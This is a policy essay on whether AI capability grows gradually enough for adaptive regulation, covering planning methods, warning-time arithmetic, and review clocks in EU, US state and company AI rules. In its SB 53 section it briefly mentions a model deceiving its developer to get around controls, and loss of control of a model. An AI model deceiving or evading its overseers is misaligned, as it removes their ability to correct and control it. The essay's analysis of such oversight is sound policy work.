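# The assumption of gradual progress behind iterative and adaptive AI regulation

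## Regulation that plans to learn, and how planners test its assumptions

In iterative (or adaptive) regulation, officials start with provisional rules and plan to revise them as evidence arrives. Governments have used this approach for air pollution, medicines and flood defence, and several of the newer laws on artificial intelligence (AI) require officials to review the rules after a set number of years. Officials therefore don't have to get the rules right the first time, but they can revise them in time only if they can keep up with changes in what they regulate. For AI, this condition is the incremental-progress assumption, the premise that AI capability rises slowly and visibly enough for institutions to observe it and respond in time.

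Two older bodies of work help in judging that premise. Scholars of regulation have asked how often agencies actually update their rules, and military planners at RAND, a US research institute, developed a method for finding the premises that could make a plan fail if they turned out to be false.

### Planned adaptive regulation

US presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing regulations, but most of these efforts achieved little. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for programmes that did better. They required that the government had committed in advance to re-examine the rule from scratch, and that someone was systematically collecting new facts for that re-examination.

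They assembled 32 federal initiatives, most of them in environment, health and safety, and then discarded over half because they could not establish that the initiative had gone ahead or that it had affected the substance of any rule. Six of the discarded cases were policy statements that promised a review every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that an agency had carried out any of these reviews. Other cases met only one of the two conditions. Some agencies changed or scrapped rules without gathering new evidence on the rules' effects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration produced a series of studies on how past road-safety rules had worked, but its staff knew of no instance in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

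Five programmes met the survey's criteria: the national air quality standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and two National Academies programmes that revise nutrition standards, one for people and one for animals. The survey was informal and its authors expected that more digging might turn up others, so the result is better read as a sign that such programmes are few than as an exact count.

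The air quality programme is the most developed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six pollutants, and Congress requires it to review the science behind each limit every five years. EPA research staff first summarise what scientists know about the pollutant's effects on people, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. The EPA's policy officials wait for that check before considering whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency. Congress also voted more money for research on particulate matter, the fine particles in dirty air, than the EPA had requested, and a ten-year research effort followed on the questions the coming reviews would have to settle. Early policy dealt with visible black smoke. When studies tied the worst health effects to smaller particles, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later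 to those under 2.5.

The EPA has also missed its deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. McCray and colleagues are not very concerned about the delays, and suggest that the pace of the science might justify a cycle longer than five years. That seems right for soot, because the pollutant stays much the same between reviews and it is mostly knowledge about it that changes. A late review harms health by leaving an outdated limit in force, but a regulator of a fast-moving technology may also find that the technology itself has changed by the time of the review.

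Aviation safety investigations follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to go to every civil aviation accident, and authorities have implemented over 80 percent of its well over 10,000 safety recommendations. The Board also studies near misses but still learns mainly from crashes, so its method suits harms that occur one accident at a time.

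Such programmes are rare partly because agencies have reasons beyond inertia to dislike them. It is hard to make a company comply with a rule that may soon be relaxed, reversals look weak, and re-examining old rules uses up a budget that barely covers new ones. Regulated firms may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing, though McCray and colleagues offer this only as speculation. In the cases of air quality, drugs and aviation, the push came from outside the agency. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) adopted both of McCray and colleagues' conditions almost unchanged. In *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015), it concedes that periodic revision might discourage investment, but argues that a supposedly final rule becomes outdated anyway, until a crisis forces an abrupt overhaul.

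### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it easily, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is embedded in the economy and hard to change. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) quotes Collingridge as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that part of the later difficulty is political, because constituencies form around a technology, acquire an interest in its continuing, and obstruct control. Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct, watching their effects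 closely and staying flexible. Planned adaptive regulation is an attempt to write something close to this into law.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it, so the gap between them widens. In a 2011 book that IRGC quotes, Gary Marchant identified two basic remedies, which are to slow or stop scientific progress and to improve the legal system's capacity to adapt. The pacing problem can occur without the Collingridge dilemma, and vice versa, although some writers treat them as one idea. A technology that spreads over fifty years can still become entrenched before anyone understands its harms. A fast one can develop before a legislature is able to respond, even when everyone knows exactly what the danger is, and better evidence then won't help much unless the response also gets quicker.

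### Assumption-based planning

The vocabulary for discussing a plan's assumptions comes largely from the US Army. In the late 1980s the Army was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead, usually by extrapolating trends into a most likely future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting from the plan instead, listing its assumptions, and asking which of them might fail. In a later book of the same title, Dewar explains the method using the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio.

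An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would force a change of plan, and *vulnerable* if some plausible event within the planning period would make it fail. The two properties are independent. In a plan for dinner on Friday, the assumption that the guest is free is load-bearing whatever the occasion, but it is fairly safe for a spouse's birthday and vulnerable for a first date. The assumptions that deserve attention have both properties, and the dangerous ones are often those that nobody wrote down, such as the belief that the guest likes seafood.

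For each such assumption, the planner prepares three things. A *signpost* is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that the assumption is failing or about to fail, such as a forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner. A *shaping action* is a step to keep the assumption true, such as taking an unreliable car to the garage. A *hedging action* is a step taken now to limit the damage if the assumption fails anyway, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car. Later writers added the *trigger*, a value of the signpost at which someone must take, or at least consider, a specified action.

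Good signposts are hard to find. Dewar and colleagues wanted them to be unambiguous and not faked. One of their Army exercises imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and they concluded that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not settle whether this had happened. Technological change looked easier to track, because weapons developers hold demonstrations and it is roughly known how long a weapon takes to reach the field after one. But they also mention the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, whose effect came as a surprise on the battlefield. They argue that planners should hedge immediately where such a surprise is possible.

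How long a planner can afford to wait is a matter of comparing two periods. *Warning time* is the time between a signpost being crossed and the harm or capability it warns of. *Response time* is the time an institution needs to detect the change, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. In the 1993 report the comparison takes the form of a small decision tree:

1. Will there be a warning that the assumption is failing? If so, is the warning long enough for the action to take effect? If it is, the planner can wait for the signpost. If it isn't, the planner should consider acting now.
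2. If there will be no warning, would the action still do any good once the assumption had plainly failed? If it could be completed quickly enough, waiting is still safe. Otherwise the planner should again consider acting now.

Waiting for a signpost is safe when warning time is at least as long as response time. A review clause in a statute is a decision to wait, so this condition applies whether or not the legislators considered it.

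The method's inventors acknowledged that it has no strong evidence behind it. They wrote that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and that following one plan for years would not prove it either without a rival plan for comparison. The method also depends on its users' imagination. The Army, for example, had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Several things could have ended that, and the one that did, the disappearance of the Soviet threat, would not have seemed the most plausible.

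### Adaptive pathways

A signpost gives planners little guidance on what to do next. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) supplied that guidance for water management by combining a planning method descended from RAND's with a technique for sequencing actions. Its central idea is the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which an action no longer meets its objective. At that point the planner must switch to another action. The possible switches form something like a metro map, with several lines running to the same destination and stations where planners can change lines.

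Their illustrative map covers a hundred years. The current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, leaving four actions to choose from. Two of them meet the targets for the whole century in every climate scenario. A third reaches its own tipping point within about five years. The fourth meets the targets in all scenarios but one, so choosing it means accepting a risk and watching for that scenario. The map is meant to let a government commit to what it needs soon and see which later options an early choice would close off.

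The dates on such a map need only be roughly right. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of a tipping point that comes in fifty years on average, forty at the earliest and sixty at the latest. Planners can tolerate that ten-year error because the tipping point approaches slowly and the alternatives are ready in advance.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences are a practical example of these ideas. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, closes against storm tides from the North Sea, and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments provide the rest of the protection. Sea level is rising, but nobody can say in advance by how much. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, therefore adopted a plan in 2012 that is based on a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but that it can adapt to as much as 2.7 metres (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary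 2100*, 2016).

The Agency monitors ten indicators, checks them every five years and fully revises the plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists them as sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the barrier, the people and property at risk, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the river, and attitudes to flooding. Some have a definite limit. For example, the barrier can close about fifty times a year on average before closures leave too little time for maintenance, so the Agency can use a forecast of when closures will pass fifty to work out when the walls upstream must be higher. When projections change, the Agency moves the dates of the works but keeps the heights set for each stage.

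The slowest item is the barrier itself. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets a deadline of 2040 for choosing among seven options and 2070 for having an upgraded barrier, a new one or some other replacement scheme in operation. The thirty years between must cover planning, approval, detailed design and construction, and the Agency gives no separate figure for construction. In the meantime, it intends to secure land for every option still open, which is a textbook hedging action.

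The plan can tolerate a response time as long as thirty years because the sea rises slowly. Sea level in the estuary rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year on average between 1911 and 2018, and by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. Despite this marked acceleration, at the faster rate the water rises less than 2 centimetres between five-yearly checks and about 11 centimetres in thirty years, while the first round of works will raise some downstream walls by 30 to 60 centimetres. If the whole 2.7 metres arrived between 2012 and 2100, the average rise would be about 3 centimetres a year, or 15 between checks. That would be alarming, but a tide gauge would show it long before it became overwhelming. The gauge is also a good signpost by RAND's standard because it directly measures what causes the damage, its readings are public, and the sea cannot manipulate them.

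The plan's first full revision revealed a different kind of weakness. The planners had badly underestimated how long parts of their own response would take, even though the technology was familiar and the hazard slow-moving. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the deadline for deciding on the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval, and that the estimated time needed to plan the downstream works rose from five years to between ten and fifteen. The deadline for raising the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050. The planners had time to correct the mistake because they found it decades before it would have affected the works.

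### Three terms from AI

AI policy has equivalents of the barrier and the tide gauge, and three terms come up often. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a few companies build them. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, so a model may be doing real work that outsiders haven't seen. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

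## What the incremental-progress assumption claims

OpenAI sets out a version of the incremental-progress assumption in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to arrive in one leap. It now expects a "continuous world", in which developers make each system safe by learning from the one before, and it releases models step by step partly to give society time to adapt. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objects in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that the post is confusing about how fast OpenAI expects progress to be. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, disputed the post's history. He argued that the company had already released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons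 at each one, while by its own account it was preparing for a leap (Fortune, 2025). A company can therefore release models in steps whatever pace of progress it expects.

Regulators have a similar ideal. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) calls for agencies to keep gathering evidence and adjusting throughout a rule's life, and to improve the way they learn as they go. That is good advice if the lessons still apply when the agency gets round to using them. Whether they do depends on four claims:

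1. Capability gains within one review cycle are bounded, so that rules written at the start of the cycle still roughly fit at the end.
2. Regulators can see the gains before they matter.
3. Early harms are small enough for people to learn from and repair.
4. Institutions can act within the warning time.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

The claim that gains are bounded concerns both their size and their kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power (compute). Developers have since found that they can also improve results by using more compute while the model works on an answer, which a training-compute threshold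 doesn't measure. Even a modest gain can therefore make a rule outdated if regulators didn't expect that kind of gain.

How visible a model's capabilities are depends a good deal on who is using it. Companies deploy their most capable systems internally first, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and public release then brings in more observers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that a company may miss a capability in its own model, but that its users between them will probably find it. They add that someone outside the company could discover a better way to prompt a model already on sale or connect it to tools, giving users everywhere an unexpected ability that nobody has tested for safety.

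The claim about early harms has some recent support. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is how learning from small failures should work, though here the developer did the learning. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that real-world use routinely produces such failures. Products like self-driving cars have to run in real conditions and go wrong there before they improve, which takes time because data arrive slowly and people are reluctant to be test subjects. If so, the need for real-world use both limits the gains and produces failures to learn from.

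It doesn't cover every harm, however. Shah and colleagues limit their paper to severe harms because waiting to observe them in real use would be too dangerous. Aviation investigators can learn from crashes because one crash doesn't destroy the rest of the fleet. Even a technology that improved very slowly could cause irreparable damage the first time it did serious harm, so the claim about early harms can fail at any rate of progress.

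Institutions can also respond too late to slow change, as the Thames planners nearly did. Fast progress makes this more likely, because the time people need to understand a new technology may not shrink when progress speeds up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes this point and adds that rapid progress could also push officials into hasty decisions, such as restrictions that are too broad or that nobody can enforce. Decisions like these don't count as responses unless they deal with the problem.

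### The warning-time condition

Response time has three parts, so the condition for waiting on a signpost becomes:

**warning time ≥ detection time + decision time + implementation time**

Detection starts when a model crosses the signpost and ends when officials know that it has. Implementation ends when the new requirement changes what companies do, not when the law passes.

Warning time depends on how far below the dangerous level officials place the signpost and how fast capability grows. Suppose they place it three doublings below the level they consider dangerous, at one eighth of that level. If capability doubles every four months, they have 12 months of warning. If it doubles every month, they have 3. An institution that needs 9 months to respond (2 to detect the change, 4 to decide and 3 to implement) would finish three months early in the first case and six months late in the second.

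By the same arithmetic, capability grows between scheduled reviews by a factor of 2^(T/d), where T is the length of the review cycle and d is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in four years | Warning from a signpost three doublings below the danger | Is a 9-month response in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3.3-fold | about 116-fold | 21 months | Yes |
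| 4 months | 8-fold | 4,096-fold | 12 months | Yes |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | about 281 trillion-fold | 3 months | No |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. Researchers have published estimates of time-horizon growth near the four-month and seven-month rates, but the monthly rate is invented, and it could hardly last for four years given the absurd number it produces in that column. "Doubling" also makes sense only on some measures, such as a time horizon, which can grow from two hours to four. A test score of 60 percent can't double because the maximum is 100 percent. A model with a time horizon eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as useful or as dangerous.

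A modest difference in doubling time becomes a large difference in capability over a long review cycle. If capability doubles every four months rather than every seven, it is a little over twice as high after one year and about 35 times as high after four. A four-year review interval that looks reasonable at the slower rate may be far too long at the faster one, and legislators have to choose the interval before they know which rate they will get.

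Officials who face faster growth could place the signpost earlier, but an earlier signpost is weaker evidence of danger. With monthly doublings and a 9-month response, they would need nine doublings of warning, which puts the signpost at 1/512 of the dangerous level. Suppose that the danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or about 160 hours. A signpost three doublings below that is a 20-hour task, which is at least some evidence that the danger is approaching. A signpost nine doublings below is a task of about 19 minutes. Officials would find it hard to justify strict rules on that evidence, because a model that can do 19 minutes of skilled work may never reach the dangerous level.

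Detection is often the easiest part of the response to overlook. If officials test models only every six months, a model may cross the signpost the day after a test and go unnoticed for nearly six months. The response then takes up to 13 months (6 plus 4 plus 3), and the institution fails even if the doubling time stays at four months.

### Speed, acceleration, jumps and sudden impacts

People who argue about whether AI progress will be "gradual" often mean different things by the word. Fast progress means a short doubling time, and accelerating progress means a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. In a capability jump, a gain that would have taken years on the earlier trend arrives at once or nearly so. A sudden impact is an abrupt change in the world, and it can follow from a capability that grew smoothly.

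If progress accelerates, regulators will overestimate how much warning time they have. Suppose that capability has been doubling every four months when a model crosses the signpost, and officials expect the danger to arrive three doublings later, in a year. If the next doublings take four months, two months and one month, the danger arrives in seven months, and the 9-month response is too late. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, any number of further doublings would fit within eight months. No real process could continue like that indefinitely, but a few such doublings would be enough to make the response too late.

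Growth is faster than exponential when the relative growth rate, meaning the gain per month as a share of the current level, rises. The doubling time, which is about 0.69 divided by that rate, then gets shorter. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) gives this formula but looks for faster-than-exponential growth in the third derivative of capability, the rate at which acceleration itself changes. A sustained positive third derivative can't distinguish such growth from ordinary exponential growth, because an exponential curve with a constant doubling time has one too. Orban tried his detection method only on simulated data, so it doesn't yet show which kind of curve AI is on.

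AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. It gives the example of a 2007 jump in computer chess ratings worth a bit over five years of progress, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a four-year jump in 2008. The discrepancy shows how the size of a jump depends on the way the analyst extends the earlier trend. By this measure, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development isn't strictly a jump, since each step comes only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts grants that if the loop sped up enough, it would look much like a jump to the people living through it.

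Whether progress looks gradual also depends on the length of the record. A LessWrong post, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, observes that the growth of the world economy over 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, although the industrial revolution looks sudden on that scale. The post adopts the AI researcher Paul Christiano's description of such growth as "continuous, but fast". The description is accurate, but a legislature on the steep part of the curve could still struggle to keep up.

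Shah and colleagues show how much these meanings can differ. Their safety plan relies on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase. The plan allows for surprises that are "not too large", "not too frequent" and "not too general". But it makes no assumption about how fast capabilities rise in calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, they write, there is a significant chance of a large jump in calendar time, and approximate continuity would still hold because the automated research effort counts as an input. A developer can handle this by testing its models after every increase in compute, whether the increases come a year or a week apart. Statutes set review dates by the calendar, so regulators also need a considerably stronger assumption about progress over time.

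AI Impacts illustrates how gradual progress can have sudden impacts with the example of boats that improve a little every year until one can reach the next island, which changes the islanders' lives in a day. AI Impacts considers this a weak reason to expect jumps in the things people value. If everyone knows that a slightly faster gun would be worth a hundred times more, manufacturers will invest heavily in developing it. The resulting product will be much better but also much more expensive, so buyers will see no sudden leap in value for money. This reply seems sound for benefits that people pay for, but it is less reassuring about harm that arises as a by-product. Nobody is bidding up the price of a model's ability to help with an attack, and that ability may cross the threshold of usefulness while the model's developer is working on something else.

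*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is still in a gradual regime, and they illustrate the problem with treating these ideas as one. One test is whether simple scaling models still predict performance. Another is whether labour markets, education and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Capability that doubled every month exactly as predicted would pass the prediction test but could easily fail the adaptation test.

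### Three hypothetical cases

*Smooth but fast public progress.* Every developer publishes its test results and releases each model as soon as it is finished, and the time horizon doubles every month without a break. The institution with the 9-month response still fails, because a signpost three doublings out gives it only three months. Settling the decision in advance would cut the response to five months, which is still too slow. *Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when progress is continuous, overseers can notice critical measurements getting steeper and slow or pause development. In this case they would certainly notice, but they would also need the authority to slow development and the ability to use it within weeks.

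*A jump in one narrow field.* In this case, a new model is six years ahead of the trend at finding flaws in software but otherwise about where everyone expected. Shah and colleagues expect that weakness in a model's other abilities would often limit what anyone could do with such a spike. There is no warning time in this field, so the outcome depends on whether people can repair the early harm. They have a reasonable chance, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix the flaws, and Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence in largely digital fields could keep pace with each other. The prospects would be much worse if the jump were in designing viruses because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time. A six-year jump in either field would leave most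 of an AI law intact, but for viruses the safeguards would have to be in place beforehand.

*Smooth progress hidden inside one company.* Capability doubles every four months, the rate at which the 9-month response succeeded, but the leading company uses its new models internally for eight months before releasing or reporting anything. Its model crosses the signpost on the first day of that period. By the time outsiders find out, two of the three doublings have happened and only four months of warning are left. Outsiders see no change for eight months and then a sudden fourfold gain, while the company's own records show a smooth curve. Slower progress would help, but reporting the crossing when it happened would have been enough to give the institution its full year. If the model were dangerous in internal use and never came out, outsiders would get no warning.

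### When progress stalls

The assumption can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose that legislators expect capability to keep doubling every four months, and impose strict and expensive licensing to prepare for models eight times as capable as today's. Then progress stalls for several years. The dangerous models never appear, companies go on paying for licences, and small firms that might have built useful and harmless products stay out of the market. A scheduled review would let officials relax the rules, and the harm from relaxing them late is seldom irreversible. But officials might not relax them, given how few working programmes of planned review McCray and colleagues found.

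Rules can also lose their purpose when progress continues by another route. Leicht writes in *A Moving Target* that the European Union's AI Act first concentrated on deployed systems, just before the field moved towards general-purpose models. Legislators then added training-compute thresholds and pre-deployment duties, but these also fitted badly once developers shifted towards using more compute when models are run and releasing models in stages. He considers precaution a treacherous basis for regulating a technology that changes direction this often.

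AI could still be dangerous after a stall, because progress could resume faster than before, when governments had stopped paying attention. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024), Leicht argues that a plateau would make politicians complacent and discredit the people who had warned of fast progress, even on matters where they were right. Meanwhile, chips would keep getting cheaper and businesses would keep building AI into their products. When a new method arrived, developers could immediately apply much more compute to it, and it would spread quickly through products that already used AI. He asks readers to imagine what effect the current language models would have had if compute had been 100 times more cost-efficient when developers first built them.

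Leicht advises making fewer confident predictions and giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field however it develops. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly starts from the premise that public bodies should choose arrangements that stay usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. During a stall, that would mean suspending the expensive duties while keeping the people who measure the models.

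## Review clocks in current AI laws and company policies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, assumes that AI progress will be incremental. Its findings state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This plan works only if legislators learn of those risks while they can still pass a useful law. Whether they do depends on how soon companies must report, how often officials must review the rules, and what officials can change without going back to the legislature.

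### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the oldest and broadest of the current laws. The *EU AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, dates the proposal to April 21, 2021 and the adoption to March 13, 2024. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and these took effect on August 2, 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

The Act as adopted has two main review clocks. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, part of an online guide to the Act, the Commission must check once a year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after, it must also do a wider evaluation and report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments.

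The Commission can make some changes itself through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. It can use them to revise the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. That threshold is 10^25 operations of training compute. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by three months.

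The Commission can't add a banned practice in the same way. The EU needed a new regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applicants. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the legislature adopted it on July 8, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it took effect on July 27, and the high-risk duties will now start on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first of those duties had been due to start on August 2, 2026, six days after the postponement took effect.

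The Omnibus is evidence that the EU can amend the Act in about eight months when it is in a hurry. However, a postponement adds no duties for companies to prepare for. New duties usually come with time to prepare, and developers of general-purpose models had a year. The postponement also means that officials will have little experience to draw on for the wider evaluation. If the 2028 deadline holds, they will have had eight months with the first high-risk duties, and the last ones will start on the day the report is due.

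The code of practice for general-purpose models should be the quickest part of the system to revise. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office can organise a revision without legislation, but the Act requires it to do so only "as appropriate" and sets no interval. Drafting of the first version began in autumn 2024 and ended on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

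The code itself relies less on fixed schedules. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that a developer that signs the code must update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gains new tools or uses more compute while answering. The developer decides what counts as material. The code also sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm, and the Commission has separate powers to restrict or recall a model.

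### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and put most duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Compute for later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but compute that the model uses while answering doesn't.

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, on the second attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. He wrote in his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators replaced that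 power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, according to another California Legislature analysis.

The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to review the reporting deadlines or the safety requirements, and its recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. Without new legislation, state officials can mainly adjust which federal rules count as an acceptable substitute for California's own incident reporting.

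Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's strategy as structured transparency first, to build the evidence for later regulation. Companies must publish a safety framework, and must report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

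For most incidents, these short deadlines start only after someone has been hurt. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if they result in death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model becoming able to help build a biological weapon isn't an incident. Legislators can therefore learn from incident reports that a law has failed, but they will rarely get the early warning that the plan requires.

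For models that have not yet been released, the main warning is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Large developers must send this summary to the same office every three months, but a developer may instead specify "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. None of the three states requires a company to report how much of its own AI research its models now do.

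AGORA's *California SB 53* entry records that the bill was introduced on January 7, 2025 and enacted on September 29. It took effect on January 1, 2026, so the process took just under a year, or nearly two years counting the earlier failed attempt.

New York's version took longer, with almost 22 months between its introduction and its effective date. A wiki article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, dates the introduction to March 5, 2025. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the bill in June, the governor signed it in December, and she signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole text before any of it had applied. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

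New York's law is the most flexible of the three. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write implementing rules and consider additional reporting requirements. If officials found the quarterly summaries too thin, they could try to fix that without a new statute. A developer that wants a different schedule for its summaries needs the office's agreement. Companies have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with any recommended updates to the law. But the compute threshold is in the statute, and the rulemaking clause does not expressly let the office change it.

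Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, evidently helped by having two examples to copy. The bill number dates from January 2025, but a better starting point for the timeline is February 3, 2026, when a separate bill with the same title appeared, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The legislature adopted SB 315 on May 29 after four floor amendments in the Senate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the bill was signed on July 6 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

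The most demanding parts of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* start later, however. Companies need not publish a safety framework or hire an independent auditor until January 2028, and the first yearly report with recommended updates is due by January 2029. The act's operative sections contain no general rulemaking power like New York's. According to the Daily Herald, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it with the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel. The comparison is partly fair, but governments had decades to learn how to regulate those technologies.

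### The United Kingdom

The UK has no frontier AI statute to review. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banking. In July 2024, a new government said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but its AI update of September 7, 2026 lists no such bill. A week after that update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

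This approach helps when the technology changes direction, because a regulator can rewrite its guidance in weeks and Parliament has no outdated definition of a frontier model to repeal. But guidance can't give a regulator new powers. If ministers wanted to compel a developer to report on an internal model and no existing power covered the case, they would first have to pass the kind of law that took California a year and New York nearly two.

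### Company frameworks

Developers also regulate themselves, through commitments such as "if a model can do X, we will do Y". A company might promise that if a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, it will strengthen its security and filters before releasing the model. The "if" clause is a trigger in the planners' sense. Because the company sets the trigger, runs the tests and carries out the action, it can respond much faster than a legislature.

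Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first well-known example. The original version, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which also accounts for better training methods, and every three months regardless. This is close to what Shah and colleagues recommend, because testing becomes more frequent when development speeds up. Anthropic also promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

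Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. There is a serious argument for the change, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But outsiders who were counting on a pause as a response to fast progress can no longer count on it in a close race, when progress is likely to be fast. Companies can quickly loosen their rules as well as tighten them.

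The state laws turn some of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer must review the framework at least once a year but may change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The legislature thus made the framework enforceable without fixing what it must contain. A company whose model is about to cross a threshold can move the threshold first and publish its justification up to 30 days later. Its reputation would suffer somewhat, and it must not make materially misleading statements about the risk, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve the change.

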